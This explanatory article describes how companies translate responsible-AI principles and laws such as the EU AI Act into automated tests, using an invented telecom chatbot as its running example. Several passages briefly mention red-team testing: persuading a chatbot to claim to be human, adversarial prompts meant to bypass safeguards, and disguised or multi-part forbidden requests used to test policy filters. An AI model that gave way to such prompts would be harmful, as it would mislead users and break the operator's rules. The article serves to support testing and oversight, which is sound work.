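# How companies turn responsible-AI principles into automated checks on deployed models

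## Principles, controls and the systems they apply to

Responsible AI usually refers to a company's efforts to keep its AI systems within limits set by law or by the company itself. Many companies publish a short list of principles, often including fairness, reliability and privacy. A principle is a broad commitment, such as "our AI treats people fairly". Because it covers every system the company runs, it gives engineers working on a particular system very little guidance. To enforce it, the company needs controls, which are measures that people or software carry out to prevent, detect or correct a breach. A check is a control that software can run repeatedly and that returns a score or a pass or fail. Companies want checks because a busy chatbot can hold more conversations in a day than any team could read.

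As an example, an invented telephone company has two AI systems. One is a chatbot that answers customers' questions about bills and refunds from the company's own documents. The company bought the chatbot's language model from an AI developer and built the rest itself. The other system is a churn predictor, which the company trained on its own customer records to estimate how likely each customer is to cancel. The company sends a discount, known as a retention offer, to customers with high estimates. Some of its customers live in the European Union.

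### From principle to evidence

Suppose the invented company has promised to be "open with customers about when we use AI". This principle has a law behind it. Under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, the provider of a system that deals directly with people must design it so that they know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. The notice must be clear, and it must come no later than the first interaction. (The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has the current wording.)

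The invented company's control is a fixed line, "You are chatting with an AI assistant," at the start of every conversation. Ordinary software inserts the line, so the language model cannot omit it. The check is a small program that runs every night. It opens six new conversations, one in each of the company's two supported languages on the website, in the phone app and by text message, and passes only if the line appears before the first reply in all six. The evidence is a record of each run: the date, the chatbot version, the six transcripts, the result and, after a failure, who fixed it and when. Anyone who doubts the company's promise can trace it to a particular night's test, and an engineer who wonders why the test exists can trace it to Article 50.

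The nightly program covers only part of the duty. It can detect the notice's wording, but it cannot easily determine whether pale grey type at the edge of a phone screen counts as clear. Article 50 also brings in accessibility requirements, so someone has to try the notice with a screen reader. A designer can review the notice's clarity and accessibility whenever the page changes, but that review is a control, not an automated check. The program also doesn't test how the system replies when a customer asks, twenty messages later, whether they are talking to a real person. That requires another check, with a set of such questions and a way to judge the replies.

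Transparency about AI is easy to turn into an automated check because the law already specifies what has to happen and by when. Fairness has no such specification, so the company has to decide what counts as a breach before anyone can test for one.

### The parts of an application

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. Customers meet something larger, an application, in which the model is one part among several. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, names the usual parts. ("LLM" stands for large language model.)

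Suppose a customer of the invented company writes that she cancelled roaming in March but the company still charged her, and gives her card number for a refund. An input filter, software that inspects what users send, first removes the card number from her message. In the next step, called retrieval, the application searches the company's documents and fetches the passages on roaming refunds. The model receives her question, those passages and the system instructions (often called the system prompt), a standing text in which the company sets the tone and lists subjects to avoid. An output filter inspects the model's reply before the customer sees it, for instance for another customer's personal details, and can block it.

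An application can fail even when its model works correctly. Suppose the invented company cut its refund period from 60 days to 30, but nobody removed the old document. Retrieval fetches the old page, the model summarises it accurately, and customers are promised a refund period that the company no longer offers. The model's developer could not have caught this because it had never seen the refund policy. IMDA points out that an application can also give the right answer after fetching irrelevant documents, in which case a good score hides a fault in retrieval. IMDA therefore advises companies to test the application as a whole and its parts separately.

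The AI Act makes the same distinction between model and application. Developers of general-purpose models must give the companies that build on them enough documentation to understand what the model can and cannot do. The provider of the finished system is responsible for the duties that apply to it, and the Act's definition of a provider, in Osborne Clarke's text, includes anyone who develops a system and puts it into service under their own name. The invented company is a deployer because it uses the chatbot, but it is also the chatbot's provider. It must therefore tell customers about the AI itself, regardless of its contract with the developer.

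So far the chatbot only writes text. If the invented company let it issue refunds through the billing software, the chatbot would become an agent, an application in which the model can take actions through other software. The output filter might then have to check each proposed refund as well as the wording of each reply.

### Free text and scores

The churn predictor is also an application, though a simpler one. A statistical model takes in customer records and returns a score between 0 and 1, and a rule turns the score into a decision. If the invented company sets the cut-off at 0.6, a customer who scores 0.71 receives an offer and one who scores 0.58 does not.

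These two kinds of output need different checks. The company can check its churn scores against events by counting, three months later, how many of the customers it left alone have gone. The chatbot's output is free text, and a correct answer can be worded in many ways. "You have 30 days from the date of the bill" and "Refund requests close thirty days after billing" mean the same thing, but a program looking for an exact match would reject one of them. The check therefore needs a grader, which is a rule, a model or a person that labels an output as acceptable or not. Unlike an ordinary churn model, which always returns the same score for the same record, the chatbot may also answer the same question differently on another day. IMDA therefore recommends running tests several times to see whether the results are consistent.

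The predictor is harder to inspect than the chatbot in one respect. A reader who knows the refund policy can recognise a wrong answer from the chatbot, but nobody can tell that a score of 0.58 is unfair just by looking at it. If the predictor steers discounts away from older customers, for example, someone can detect this only by comparing age groups.

Frameworks differ in which of the two kinds of system they cover. The AI Act's definition of an AI system includes systems that produce predictions, recommendations or decisions as well as those that generate content, so it covers both of the invented company's systems. The Starter Kit covers only applications that use a language model to generate text, so it excludes the churn predictor.

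### Who does what

In the invented company, the product team builds the chatbot and runs the nightly check. The risk or compliance function interprets the law and the company's policy, and decides what the team has to show before release. Compliance decided, for example, that text messages, like the website, needed the AI notice. Internal audit, which neither builds the system nor sets the requirements, picks ten nights from the last quarter, asks for the records, and wants an explanation for the two nights that have none. Outside testers try things the company's staff did not think of, such as persuading the chatbot to claim to be human.

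These functions are kept separate so that a team with a launch date is not the only judge of its own work. US bank supervisors also treat them as distinct. A framework for bank examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026) has separate headings for testing, for performance monitoring, and for internal audit and independent challenge. The framework uses "super intelligence" where most documents use "AI". A White House order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to change the term, though legal definitions stay the same for now, as Dickey explains in *AI by any other name* (2026). In a small company, one person may have to perform two of these functions, which makes outside testers more important.

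Independent testing of AI applications is new, and Singapore has been trying to build a market for it. According to *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), an entry in the OECD's policy database, a pilot that began in February 2025 had paired 17 deployers with 16 specialist testers by May. The programme became permanent that July. Each engagement lasts up to three months and ends in a published case study or report. The testers examine the application, not the underlying model, and the programme does not grant regulatory approval.

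### What the main frameworks ask for

The EU AI Act is the only law among the frameworks that companies commonly start from. It sorts systems by risk. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, it bans nine practices, including social scoring, and classifies uses such as sorting job applications and scoring people's credit as high-risk. Some other systems must meet transparency requirements, and most face few requirements or none.

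The Act entered into force in August 2024, and all of its rules were due to apply by August 2027. The EU has since moved the dates. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were late. The dates in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* work out as follows for the invented company:

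| Date | Rules that start to apply | Effect on the invented company |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First eight bans; AI literacy of staff | Must support its staff in learning about AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model developers | Its supplier owes it documentation |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; enforcement begins | Must tell customers that the chatbot is an AI |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that makes sexual deepfakes or child abuse material; marking of generated content by systems already on the market before August 2026 | Must mark the chatbot's text as AI-generated in a form that software can read |
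| 2 December 2027 | High-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | Probably none |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI inside regulated products | None |

In December 2026, the chatbot must meet transparency duties, while the churn predictor has almost no duties under this law. The Commission's examples of high-risk use don't include choosing who gets a discount. Refusing people a phone contract because of their credit score would come much closer to those examples. The AI literacy duty is also softer than it was. Companies once had to do their best to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy, but now they must take measures to support its development and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a given level.

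One amendment is relevant to the churn predictor. To find out whether a system disadvantages an ethnic group, a company may need to know its customers' ethnicity, which European privacy law treats as specially protected data. The amended Act allows, but does not require, providers and deployers of ordinary systems to process such data to detect and correct certain serious biases. They may do so only if it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not suffice, and they must delete the data afterwards.

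The high-risk rules are the closest to a list of controls, with requirements on risk management, record-keeping and accuracy, among other things. But the detail is meant to come from harmonised standards, which are technical documents. The law presumes that a system built to these standards meets the corresponding requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing, updated in October 2026, says that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

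ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary international standard from 2023, describes a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, reviews and records a company uses to run its AI. An outside body can certify that a company has such a system. For customers, a certificate is evidence that the invented company has an orderly way of deciding how to test its chatbot, but not that the chatbot gives correct advice about refunds.

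The common reference in the United States is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency. It is also voluntary. It divides the work into four functions: govern (assign responsibility), map (understand the system and its setting), measure (assess the risks) and manage (act on them). A companion profile by Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), names twelve risks. Harmful bias is one of them, but a company still has to choose which groups to compare and how large a gap it will tolerate.

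NIST is also revising the framework. In a July 2025 plan, the White House told the agency to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. A company that bases its fairness principle on the NIST text should record which version it used.

Of the four, Singapore's Starter Kit gives the most concrete guidance on testing. IMDA prepared these voluntary guidelines using the pilot and comments from more than 60 companies, and they deal mainly with testing before release. They describe how to test for five risks: hallucination and inaccuracy, bias in decision making, undesirable content, data leakage, and vulnerability to adversarial prompts (messages written to get round the application's safeguards). They also link these tests to the NIST framework's measure function and to a group of controls in ISO/IEC 42001, so a company can use one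 set of tests to support its work under all three.

It does not supply a pass mark, the score an application must reach before release. IMDA rejects a universal pass mark because a medical diagnosis application needs a different level of accuracy from one that handles general enquiries. The invented company has to decide how many wrong refund answers in a hundred it will accept, preferably before it sees the results.

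## Turning written policy into testable requirements

The hypothetical company has to define a wrong refund answer before it can decide how many it will accept. The only relevant sentence in its policy is "Our AI is reliable." A customer might take that to mean that the chatbot gets its facts right, or only that it is available at any hour.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe how social scientists get from a vague idea to a number. They separate four levels. The background concept is everything people might mean by a word. The systematized concept is an explicit definition, tied to things that someone can observe. The measurement instruments are the means of observing them, such as a set of questions and instructions for grading the answers. The measurements are the resulting figures. Here "reliable" is the background concept, and the invented company's definition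 takes the form of a rule:

| Part of the rule | The invented company's refund rule |
|---|---|
| Scope | The billing chatbot, in both supported languages, on the website, in the app and by text message |
| Condition | A customer asks whether, or until when, they can get a refund |
| Requirement | The reply gives the current refund period (30 days from the date of the bill) and does not promise that the company will approve the refund |
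| Exception | If the customer has formally disputed the bill, the chatbot gives no period and transfers the customer to staff |
| Test | Fail if the period is missing or wrong, if the reply promises a refund, or if a customer with a disputed bill stays with the chatbot |
| Evidence | The questions, replies and grades, with the versions of the chatbot and the refund policy |

Colleagues could reasonably have disagreed about most of these rows. For example, the reply "You have 30 days" fails because it doesn't say when the 30 days start, and a customer might count from the day she paid. To apply the rule, the company writes 200 questions about refunds, including 20 from customers with disputed bills, and a grader marks each reply. If 194 replies pass, the chatbot scores 97%. This score covers only refund answers. Reliability also includes consistency over time, such as giving the same answer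 on Tuesday as on Monday, which needs its own rule.

### Definitions written by experts

Microsoft began by automating the steps that come after the definition. Magooda, Helyar and colleagues (2023), in *A Framework for Automated Measurement of Responsible AI Harms*, described a system in which experts write the definitions and language models do most of the rest. For each harm, the experts write templates for conversations and a set of grading guidelines. The guidelines include a "defect definition", which draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable output. One language model plays a user and follows the templates, and the model under test replies. GPT-4 then acts as a judge model, meaning a language model that grades output, and applies the guidelines to each conversation. The result is a defect rate:

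defect rate = conversations that meet the defect definition ÷ all conversations tested

Suppose the experts rate violent content from 1 to 10 and treat 7 or above as a defect. If 12 of 400 conversations score 7 or above, the defect rate is 3%. If another 20 score exactly 6, lowering the threshold to 6 raises the rate to 8%, although the product has not changed.

Magooda and colleagues compared GPT-4's scores with people's on 266 answers, each rated from 1 to 5 for groundedness (whether an answer follows from the documents supplied). The two scores were identical in 60% of cases and within one point in 80.5%. That agreement is hard to judge because the team had not yet measured how often two people agree with each other. In another experiment, two of the three models had the same defect rates for reproducing copyrighted songs, books and news. The team suspected that the test materials were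 too limited to tell the two apart.

They also warned that a defect rate of 0% means only that the system passed the current tests. The software runs without error even when a definition is badly written. If the invented company had forgotten to forbid promises of a refund, its check would still return a percentage every night.

Lawyers may be best placed to notice such an omission, but they rarely write software. IBM has tried giving them a simpler format. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues, 2026) describes a file that lists, for each risk, what a reply may and cannot contain. Other fields set the type of reply, such as a refusal or a transfer to a person, and the error that software should raise after a violation. In one trial, five specialists debated 102 draft policies, and a sixth person with authority in the organisation approved or rejected the results. They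 ended with 80, mainly because they merged duplicates and regrouped overlapping risks. In a second trial, three lawyers wrote a new policy from scratch. They understood the format easily, though they copied the file into Word to edit it.

Both groups largely ignored the fields for the reply type and the error. Baracaldo and colleagues think software developers can add these later. That seems right for the name of an error, but less so for the reply type. A developer should not have to make a policy decision alone, such as whether the chatbot refuses a customer with a disputed bill or transfers her to staff.

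### Extracting rules from a policy document

*Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, December 2025) describes Policy-to-Tests, a system that reads a policy document and automatically writes rules in a fixed format. For example, the telephone company's policy might include this paragraph: "Customer-facing AI must give correct refund information. It must refer customers with disputed bills to staff. We want every customer to feel valued."

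1. Software cleans the document and splits it into passages, each with an identifier so that people can trace a rule back to its source. Datla and colleagues tried single sentences, but these lost qualifications in the neighbouring text. Overlapping groups of sentences produced duplicates. Whole paragraphs worked best.
2. An optional filter looks for signs of an obligation, such as "must", "unless" or a deadline. It would probably keep the first two sentences of the invented paragraph and drop the third. It can also miss a duty that the policy expresses without any of the usual words.
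3. A language model turns each passage into one or more rules. It fills in fields for the people, data and context the rule covers, the hazard, the conditions, the exceptions and the requirement.
4. A judge model looks for faults, such as an empty scope or a requirement that conflicts with its own exception. Another model repairs them with the smallest edit it can.
5. An optional logic program looks for rules that contradict each other. If another page of the policy forbade transfers to staff outside office hours, a customer with a disputed bill at midnight would fall under both rules. A further optional test rewords the original clause slightly, to see whether the extracted rule changes when it shouldn't.
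6. The system merges duplicates, first by comparing the fields and then by comparing meaning.
7. A language model decides whether each rule has an objective pass-or-fail test, and what kind of evidence would settle it.
8. For rules that someone can test by sending inputs and reading outputs, a model writes example prompts. Some are harmless and others try to provoke a violation.

Merging similar rules can remove a distinct requirement. Datla and colleagues give an example from the AI Act's conditions for using sensitive personal data to look for bias. One extracted rule required providers to verify and document that other data would not suffice. The other required them to record why the sensitive data were necessary and why alternatives would not work. The system treated these as one obligation. But a provider could record a plausible explanation without having tried the other data, so an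 auditor might well want both rules.

The team ran the system on four documents. HIPAA, in the table, is the US law on health information.

| Document | Unique rules | Testable | Checkable from inputs and outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 8–15 | 51 | 33.3% | 0 |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework, map and measure functions | 117 | 43.6% | 7 |
| HIPAA privacy rule | 77 | 85.7% | 31 |
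| Microsoft Responsible AI Standard | 140 | 75.0% | 7 |
| All four | 385 | 62% | 45 |

The last row adds up the other four. (Datla and colleagues print higher totals, apparently because they include a fifth set of 42 rules that has no row of its own.) A tester could check only 45 of the 385 rules, about 12%, by talking to the application. More than two-thirds of those come from the health-privacy rule, much of which concerns what an organisation may disclose, and a disclosure can show up in a reply. Articles 8–15 of the AI Act deal with things like risk management, documentation and human oversight, and a chatbot's replies can't show whether its provider has a working risk management system.

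### Evidence from outside the conversation

Another 194 of the 385 rules can be tested only with evidence other than the application's inputs and outputs. Datla and colleagues use eight kinds of evidence in all. The examples in this table are from the invented company.

| Kind of evidence | Example |
|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | The chatbot's reply gives the 30-day refund period |
| Logs | Retrieval fetched the current refund policy, not the old one |
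| Configuration | The filter that removes card numbers is switched on |
| Release gate | The release software blocked a version that had skipped its tests |
| Data | The churn predictor's training data contain no records past their deletion date |
| Code repository | Every change to the system instructions has a named reviewer |
| Access | Only billing staff can edit the refund policy |
| Attestation | The head of compliance has signed the yearly review of the AI notice |

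Software can run most of these checks without sending the chatbot any questions. Access rules convert particularly well because they have yes-or-no answers, such as whether a person may open a file. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) used a language model to translate plain-English access policies into Rego, a language for writing rules that the program Open Policy Agent can enforce. Of the policies the system accepted, 95.3% produced working code, which passed 82.2% of the positive tests and 98.9% of the negative ones. If the positive tests are requests that the policy should allow, as the name suggests, the translated rules wrongly denied access more often than they wrongly granted it.

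Attestation is much weaker, because software can confirm that the head of compliance signed the review on 3 March but not that she read it. A company that reports 62% of its rules as testable should also report how many of those depend on a signature.

### How accurate the extracted rules are

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) distinguishes between coverage, which requires a rule for every relevant requirement in the policy text, and faithfulness, which requires every rule to have a basis in that text. A correct translation needs both.

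Policy-to-Tests did better at finding obligations than at describing them. Two people independently annotated each passage, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements. Measured against the resulting rules, the system covered 55% of the relevant passages in the AI Act and 71% to 76% in the other three documents. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between the contents of the system's fields and the human ones was only 0.24 for the AI Act and 0.30 for Microsoft's standard, with the other two documents in between. Missed passages may partly explain these low scores, but in a separate test with GPT-5-mini, coverage rose above 90% and similarity still stayed below 0.4. These results make it hard to accept the team's summary that the generated rules "closely match strong human baselines".

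The human annotators also found the details harder. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.83 on whether a passage contained a rule but 0.64 on which hazard the rule addressed.

The judging and repair step raised coverage from 93% to 94% with GPT-5-mini. Datla and colleagues write that it also improved coverage with the older GPT-4o-mini, but their figures show a fall from 89% to 80%. The recurring errors they list include lost qualifications, misread cross-references and blurred distinctions between "may", "should" and "shall". In the invented company's policy, changing "must refer customers with disputed bills to staff" to "should refer" would mean that failing to refer them was no longer clearly a breach.

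Processing the four documents with the system cost about $20. Experienced annotators would need 32 to 51 hours for the same work, based on the team's estimate of five to eight minutes per rule. Review offsets some of this saving. A reviewer can compare an extracted rule with its source fairly quickly, but finding a missing rule requires reading the document.

Datla and colleagues also tested whether extracted rules change how an AI agent behaves. They took three rules from the health-privacy law: use health information only for permitted purposes, do not use genetic information to decide on insurance, and disclose payments for marketing. They compiled these into live filters on an assistant's output and compared the filtered assistant with the same assistant without filters. Each version received 60 prompts, of which 20 were ordinary, 20 disguised a forbidden request, and 20 built one up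 from several parts. A judge model decided whether each response broke a rule.

| Prompts | Violations without rules | Violations with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2% | 0% |
| Disguised | 58% | 8% |
| Built from parts | 42% | 6% |
| All | 34% | 5% |

The reduction is large and is greatest where the unprotected assistant was weakest. However, the judge graded responses against descriptions of rules, so the experiment shows that filters can enforce an existing rule, but not that the three rules captured the law correctly. The experiment also did not compare these rules with ones written by a person, so it does not show whether automatic translation reduced quality.

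### Writing the AI Act as code

In *Governance-as-Code*, Paul and Nandy (2026) work from a single law, the AI Act, and write the rules themselves. Their 43 pass-or-fail criteria in Rego cover the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems and its transparency duties. The criteria run before release, at release and during use, and each result includes the number of the relevant article. The high-risk requirements would not bind the invented company's chatbot, but the company could use the same method.

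Some checks require little analysis of language. One compares a digital fingerprint of the application's document collection with the fingerprint from the last assessment, and fails if the documents have changed and nobody has reassessed the system. In the invented company, adding the new refund policy would have made this check fail, and the reassessment might have turned up the old page.

Other duties are vaguer. The Act requires "appropriate" levels of accuracy and robustness, and a program can't test for "appropriate". Paul and Nandy make the company declare three numbers and calculate the pass mark from them:

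pass mark = the higher of (minimum level) and (claimed level − tolerated drop)

Suppose a provider's documentation claims that its chatbot resists 95% of attacks, the provider tolerates a drop of 3 percentage points, and the minimum for its field is 90%. The pass mark is 92%, since 95 − 3 is higher than 90. If the provider had claimed only 91%, the pass mark would be 90%. A provider can therefore lower its pass mark by claiming less, but only down to the minimum, so it matters who sets that minimum. Paul and Nandy suggest basing it on published benchmarks or, once they exist, the EU's harmonised standards. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) doubt that the standards will help much. They expect the standards to describe procedures and leave the hard choices, including thresholds, to providers.

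Testing free text for bias also required inventing a measure. Paul and Nandy send the same request many times, changing only a detail such as the customer's apparent age or income. They then measure eight features of the replies, including how strongly the reply recommends something, how much it hedges and how many numbers it gives. The system fails if any feature differs between groups by more than chance would explain. A biased system would probably pass if the company ran only a few variations, because statistical tests rarely detect a difference in so small a sample.

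The criteria were tested on two deployed systems, a financial advice chatbot and a generator of marketing text, and the results were compared with a manual audit by lawyers and engineers. The software reproduced all eight of the audit's findings on the chatbot and all four on the generator. One finding was that the chatbot's operators had rebuilt its document collection every week without reassessing it. Over six weeks, the chatbot's rate of false statements on 500 fixed questions rose from 3.2% to 7.1%. The manual audit of the chatbot took 72 hours. The automated audit took 18 hours, including 14 that people spent reviewing the failures the software flagged.

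Two systems is a small sample, and Paul and Nandy don't report how many of the flagged failures were false alarms. The comparison also uses their own reading of the Act, which no court or regulator has confirmed. Their criteria leave out organisational duties such as quality management, and can be applied only after someone has decided whether the system is high-risk. Paul and Nandy name misplaced confidence as the main danger, since a pass shows only that a system met the criteria and thresholds that somebody wrote down.

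### Choosing a metric

Whether a model passes also depends on the metric the company chooses. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues discuss a skin cancer app that claims "99.8% accuracy" in detecting melanoma. If one person in 500 had melanoma, a program that labelled everyone healthy would also be 99.8% accurate. Accuracy gives a missed cancer the same weight as a false alarm, so choosing it as the metric is a judgement about how much each kind of mistake matters.

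Singapore's pilot, which paired deployers with outside testers, shows what companies choose in practice. In *Testing Real-World Generative AI Systems* (2025), the AI Verify Foundation, the IMDA subsidiary that ran the pilot, lists several of their metrics:

| Deployer | Concern | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| MIND Interview (screening of job candidates) | Unfair bias | Impact ratios, which compare outcomes between groups, by sex, by race and by both together |
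| Tookitaki (anti-money-laundering assistant) | Accuracy | Whether key names, dates, amounts and instructions are present and correct |
| Synapxe (public health chatbot) | Unsafe content | A points scale for how well it blocks requests outside its policy |
| Changi Airport (visitor chatbot) | Refusing too much | Share of refused requests that it should have answered |

Changi Airport's metric helps balance Synapxe's, because a chatbot that refused every question would get a perfect score if a company measured only safety.

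Metric names can mislead too. The foundation found that "faithfulness" might mean that the source documents support an answer, or only that they don't contradict it. If the invented chatbot told a customer that refunds arrive within five days, and the refund policy didn't mention timing, the reply would fail under the first meaning and pass under the second. The foundation also warns that averages can hide serious errors. A summary of a colonoscopy report might get nearly everything right but give the wrong number of polyps, which could make the whole summary worthless. The foundation therefore advises companies to have subject experts approve the exact definition of each metric.

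The bank Standard Chartered gave the most detailed account of turning its own requirements into checks. It had built a tool that drafts emails to wealthy clients from their financial data and the bank's market views, for a relationship manager to review. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *StanChart X PwC Solutions* (2025), the accounting firm PwC extracted a list of requirements from the tool's system instructions, then wrote a prompt for a judge model to decide whether each draft met each requirement. The requirements covered completeness, coherence, how engaging the email was, and internal compliance, such as avoiding promissory words (language that might sound like a guarantee of returns). The score was the percentage of requirements that a draft met.

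To test accuracy, PwC used a judge model to look for invented or contradictory statements. To test robustness, it had the tool write several emails from the same data. Software then converted each email into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated the cosine similarity between the embeddings, which ranges from −1 to 1. High scores show that the emails are consistent, but they could all contain the same mistake.

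The bank supplied 20 synthetic customer profiles with two draft emails for each, and the two firms then generated more, including unusual cases. Human experts scored a subset of the drafts to see whether their scores agreed with the judge model's. The models cost a few hundred dollars, but the bank's staff spent about 100 hours on the work and PwC's staff about 520. PwC reported that converting the requirements into working prompts took substantial technical effort. The results are confidential, so outsiders can learn from the method but can't tell how well the tool performed.

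The method has two weaknesses, which the invented company would inherit by copying it. First, a percentage of requirements met can treat unequal failures as equal. A draft that meets 19 of 20 requirements scores 95%, whether its one failure is a wrong greeting or a promise of profit. Second, a list taken from the system instructions can only show whether the tool follows those instructions. If the instructions left out one of the bank's policies, the test would not cover it.

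### When several rules apply at once

Most of these methods test one rule at a time, but a single customer message can involve several. Someone might ask the invented chatbot, "Can I still get a refund on my March bill, and did my husband get one on his?" The refund rule requires the chatbot to answer the first question, and the privacy rule requires it to withhold the answer to the second. Refusing or answering the whole message would therefore break one of the rules.

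Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Policy*, found that 47.6% of 1,000 cases from deployed chatbots involved more than one policy, and that these produced errors about three times as often as the rest. To study the problem under controlled conditions, the team generated 30 fictional companies with 882 policy rules. They broke each rule into a trigger (when it applies), a scope (which part of the reply it covers) and an effect (what it requires or forbids). They then combined rules that a single customer might run into and wrote 900 questions. Each question came with a "handling contract", which listed what the reply must include and what it must avoid. A reply failed if it left out anything required or included anything forbidden.

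Five models answered both the combined questions and separate questions about the individual rules. They failed 2.4% to 4.2% of the separate questions, but 15.9% to 49.3% of the combined ones. Longer questions were barely harder than shorter ones, so length does not seem to explain the gap. These figures come from an automatic judge, and the companies were fictional. But the team also put 90 combined questions to three real city government chatbots, and 44 replies failed. The invented company's chatbot could pass every check on the list and still mishandle a large share of ordinary messages. The company needs some tests that combine rules, each with its own statement of what a good reply contains.

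### What translation leaves out

A more basic objection is that translating policy into tests favours requirements that are easy to measure. Policy-to-Tests found no objective test for 146 of its 385 rules, including 34 of the 51 from the AI Act. People who translate the law by hand face the same difficulty. *VERA* (2026) describes COMPL-AI, an independent project that derived 18 technical requirements from the Act's principles but could connect only 12 to public benchmarks. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) calls this kind of mismatch the "benchmark-regulation gap". The risk is that people gradually forget the untested requirements because they never appear in the weekly results.

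I think the objection is right about what gets lost, but it doesn't justify leaving policies as prose. An untested promise of reliability would not have exposed any of the wrong refund dates. A company can instead keep the untestable clauses on the same list as the others, each with a named reviewer and a next review date. It can then report that it has automated 60 of 100 rules, rather than deleting the difficult 40 and reporting a perfect score.

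As a second remedy, Wallach and colleagues propose debating the definition before anyone builds the test. Their example is text that demeans social groups. A team might define it by particular patterns, such as comparing a group to animals, objects or diseases, and count how often those patterns occur. A colleague who reads the definition might notice that it omits common slurs. If the definition existed only as code, most of the people such text demeans would have no practical way to point out the omission.

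The invented company could show its refund rule to the staff who handle complaints. They might say that the customers who lose the most money never learn they could have had a refund. The rule applies only when a customer asks, so the chatbot could score 100% without helping any of these customers.

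## Choosing the risks and building the test set

The complaints staff at the invented company had noticed a harm that none of its tests covered. No company can test for every harm, so a team has to decide which risks matter for its application before it writes test cases. Specialists find this hard too. The AI Verify Foundation quotes Martin Saerbeck of AIQURIS, a testing firm, as saying that running tests and computing numbers was the easy part, and that the hard part was "knowing what tests to execute and how to interpret the results".

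### Starting from a list or from the harm

A team can start with a comprehensive list of AI risks and narrow it by rating how much each one matters for the application, as PwC and Standard Chartered did for the bank's email tool. Or the team can start by asking what would hurt the deployer and the people affected, and consult risk frameworks later. According to the AI Verify Foundation, Changi Airport began this way, and so did Fourtitude, which makes a customer-service chatbot for public bodies and utilities in Malaysia. Fourtitude worried most about offending religious, cultural and racial sensitivities. A general list might include "offensive content", but it wouldn't specify which remarks offend people in Malaysia.

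IMDA considers the list more reassuring when the stakes are high. A company that has worked through one can show a regulator why it dropped each risk. Starting from the harm is often faster, but the company may have to justify its omissions afterwards. The choice also depends on who is choosing the risks. The invented company's complaints staff know which billing mistakes make customers angriest, but they may never have heard of someone hiding instructions in a message to get round a chatbot's safeguards. IMDA says companies can combine the two approaches. I think that's sensible for a small company with a public chatbot, which can ask its complaints staff first and then use a short list to find what they missed.

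CREX, a startup whose software prepares carbon-emissions reports for hotels, chose its risks in a similar way, with guidance from IMDA and the accounting firm Deloitte. It started from the software's task of estimating emissions from invoices, purchase records and electricity bills. CREX ranked wrong figures as the top risk because they would make the reports worthless. It also prioritised leaks of its clients' data and manipulation by someone who wanted the software to report zero emissions.

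### Rating the billing chatbot's risks

The short list could be the five risks in IMDA's Starter Kit. IMDA suggests rating their severity and likelihood separately. Severity depends on whether the application is used in a high-stakes field such as health, whether it is open to the public or connected to other systems, and who could be affected (children and elderly people, for example). Likelihood rises when nobody reviews the outputs or there are too many to review properly, when users can type anything they like, or when the tasks are complex. The developer's own test results also give some idea of how often the model fails, and fine-tuning (further training on specialised data) can weaken its safeguards.

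The invented company might rate its chatbot like this:

| Risk | Severity | Likelihood | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | High | High | A wrong refund period costs customers money, and no employee sees the reply first |
| Bias in decision making | Low | Low | The chatbot explains rules but makes no decisions about customers |
| Undesirable content | Medium | Low | An offensive reply could become public, but billing questions rarely lead to one |
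| Data leakage | High | Low | Customers type personal details into the chat, and a fault could expose them |
| Vulnerability to adversarial prompts | Medium | Medium | Anyone can attack the chatbot, but it can't move money |

Most testing should therefore focus on accuracy. IMDA still advises running a small set of basic tests for risks that seem unimportant, partly because the risk rating might be wrong.

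The ratings would change if the company let the chatbot issue refunds. A successful attack could then cost money, so the severity in the last row would rise to high. Bias would matter more too, because the chatbot would be deciding who gets a refund.

The company adds a sixth risk, unclaimed refunds, because none of the first five quite covers customers who never learn that they could have had a refund. The chatbot gives these customers no false information, and it treats every group the same. The company tests for this risk with messages in which a customer describes an overcharge without asking for her money back. A reply fails if it doesn't mention the refund rule.

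### What companies tested in Singapore's pilot

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot shows what 17 deployers decided on these questions. About half of the 33 deployers and testing firms were based in Singapore, and the rest came from eight other places. Sixteen of the 17 applications were in use, though seven of those were in beta or open only to selected users. Twelve were for the deployers' own staff and five were for outside users. A person was involved in the workflow in 12 of the 17, so chatbots that answer the public unsupervised, like the invented company's, were in the minority.

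The AI Verify Foundation counts the risks that the firms tested:

| Risk | Applications |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate, incomplete or inconsistent output | 15 |
| Breach of regulations or compliance rules for the particular use | 9 |
| Unsafe content | 9 |
| Damage to reputation | 5 |
| Unfair bias | 5 |
| Security | 3 |
| Inappropriate disclosure of data | 3 |
| Too little transparency for users | 1 |

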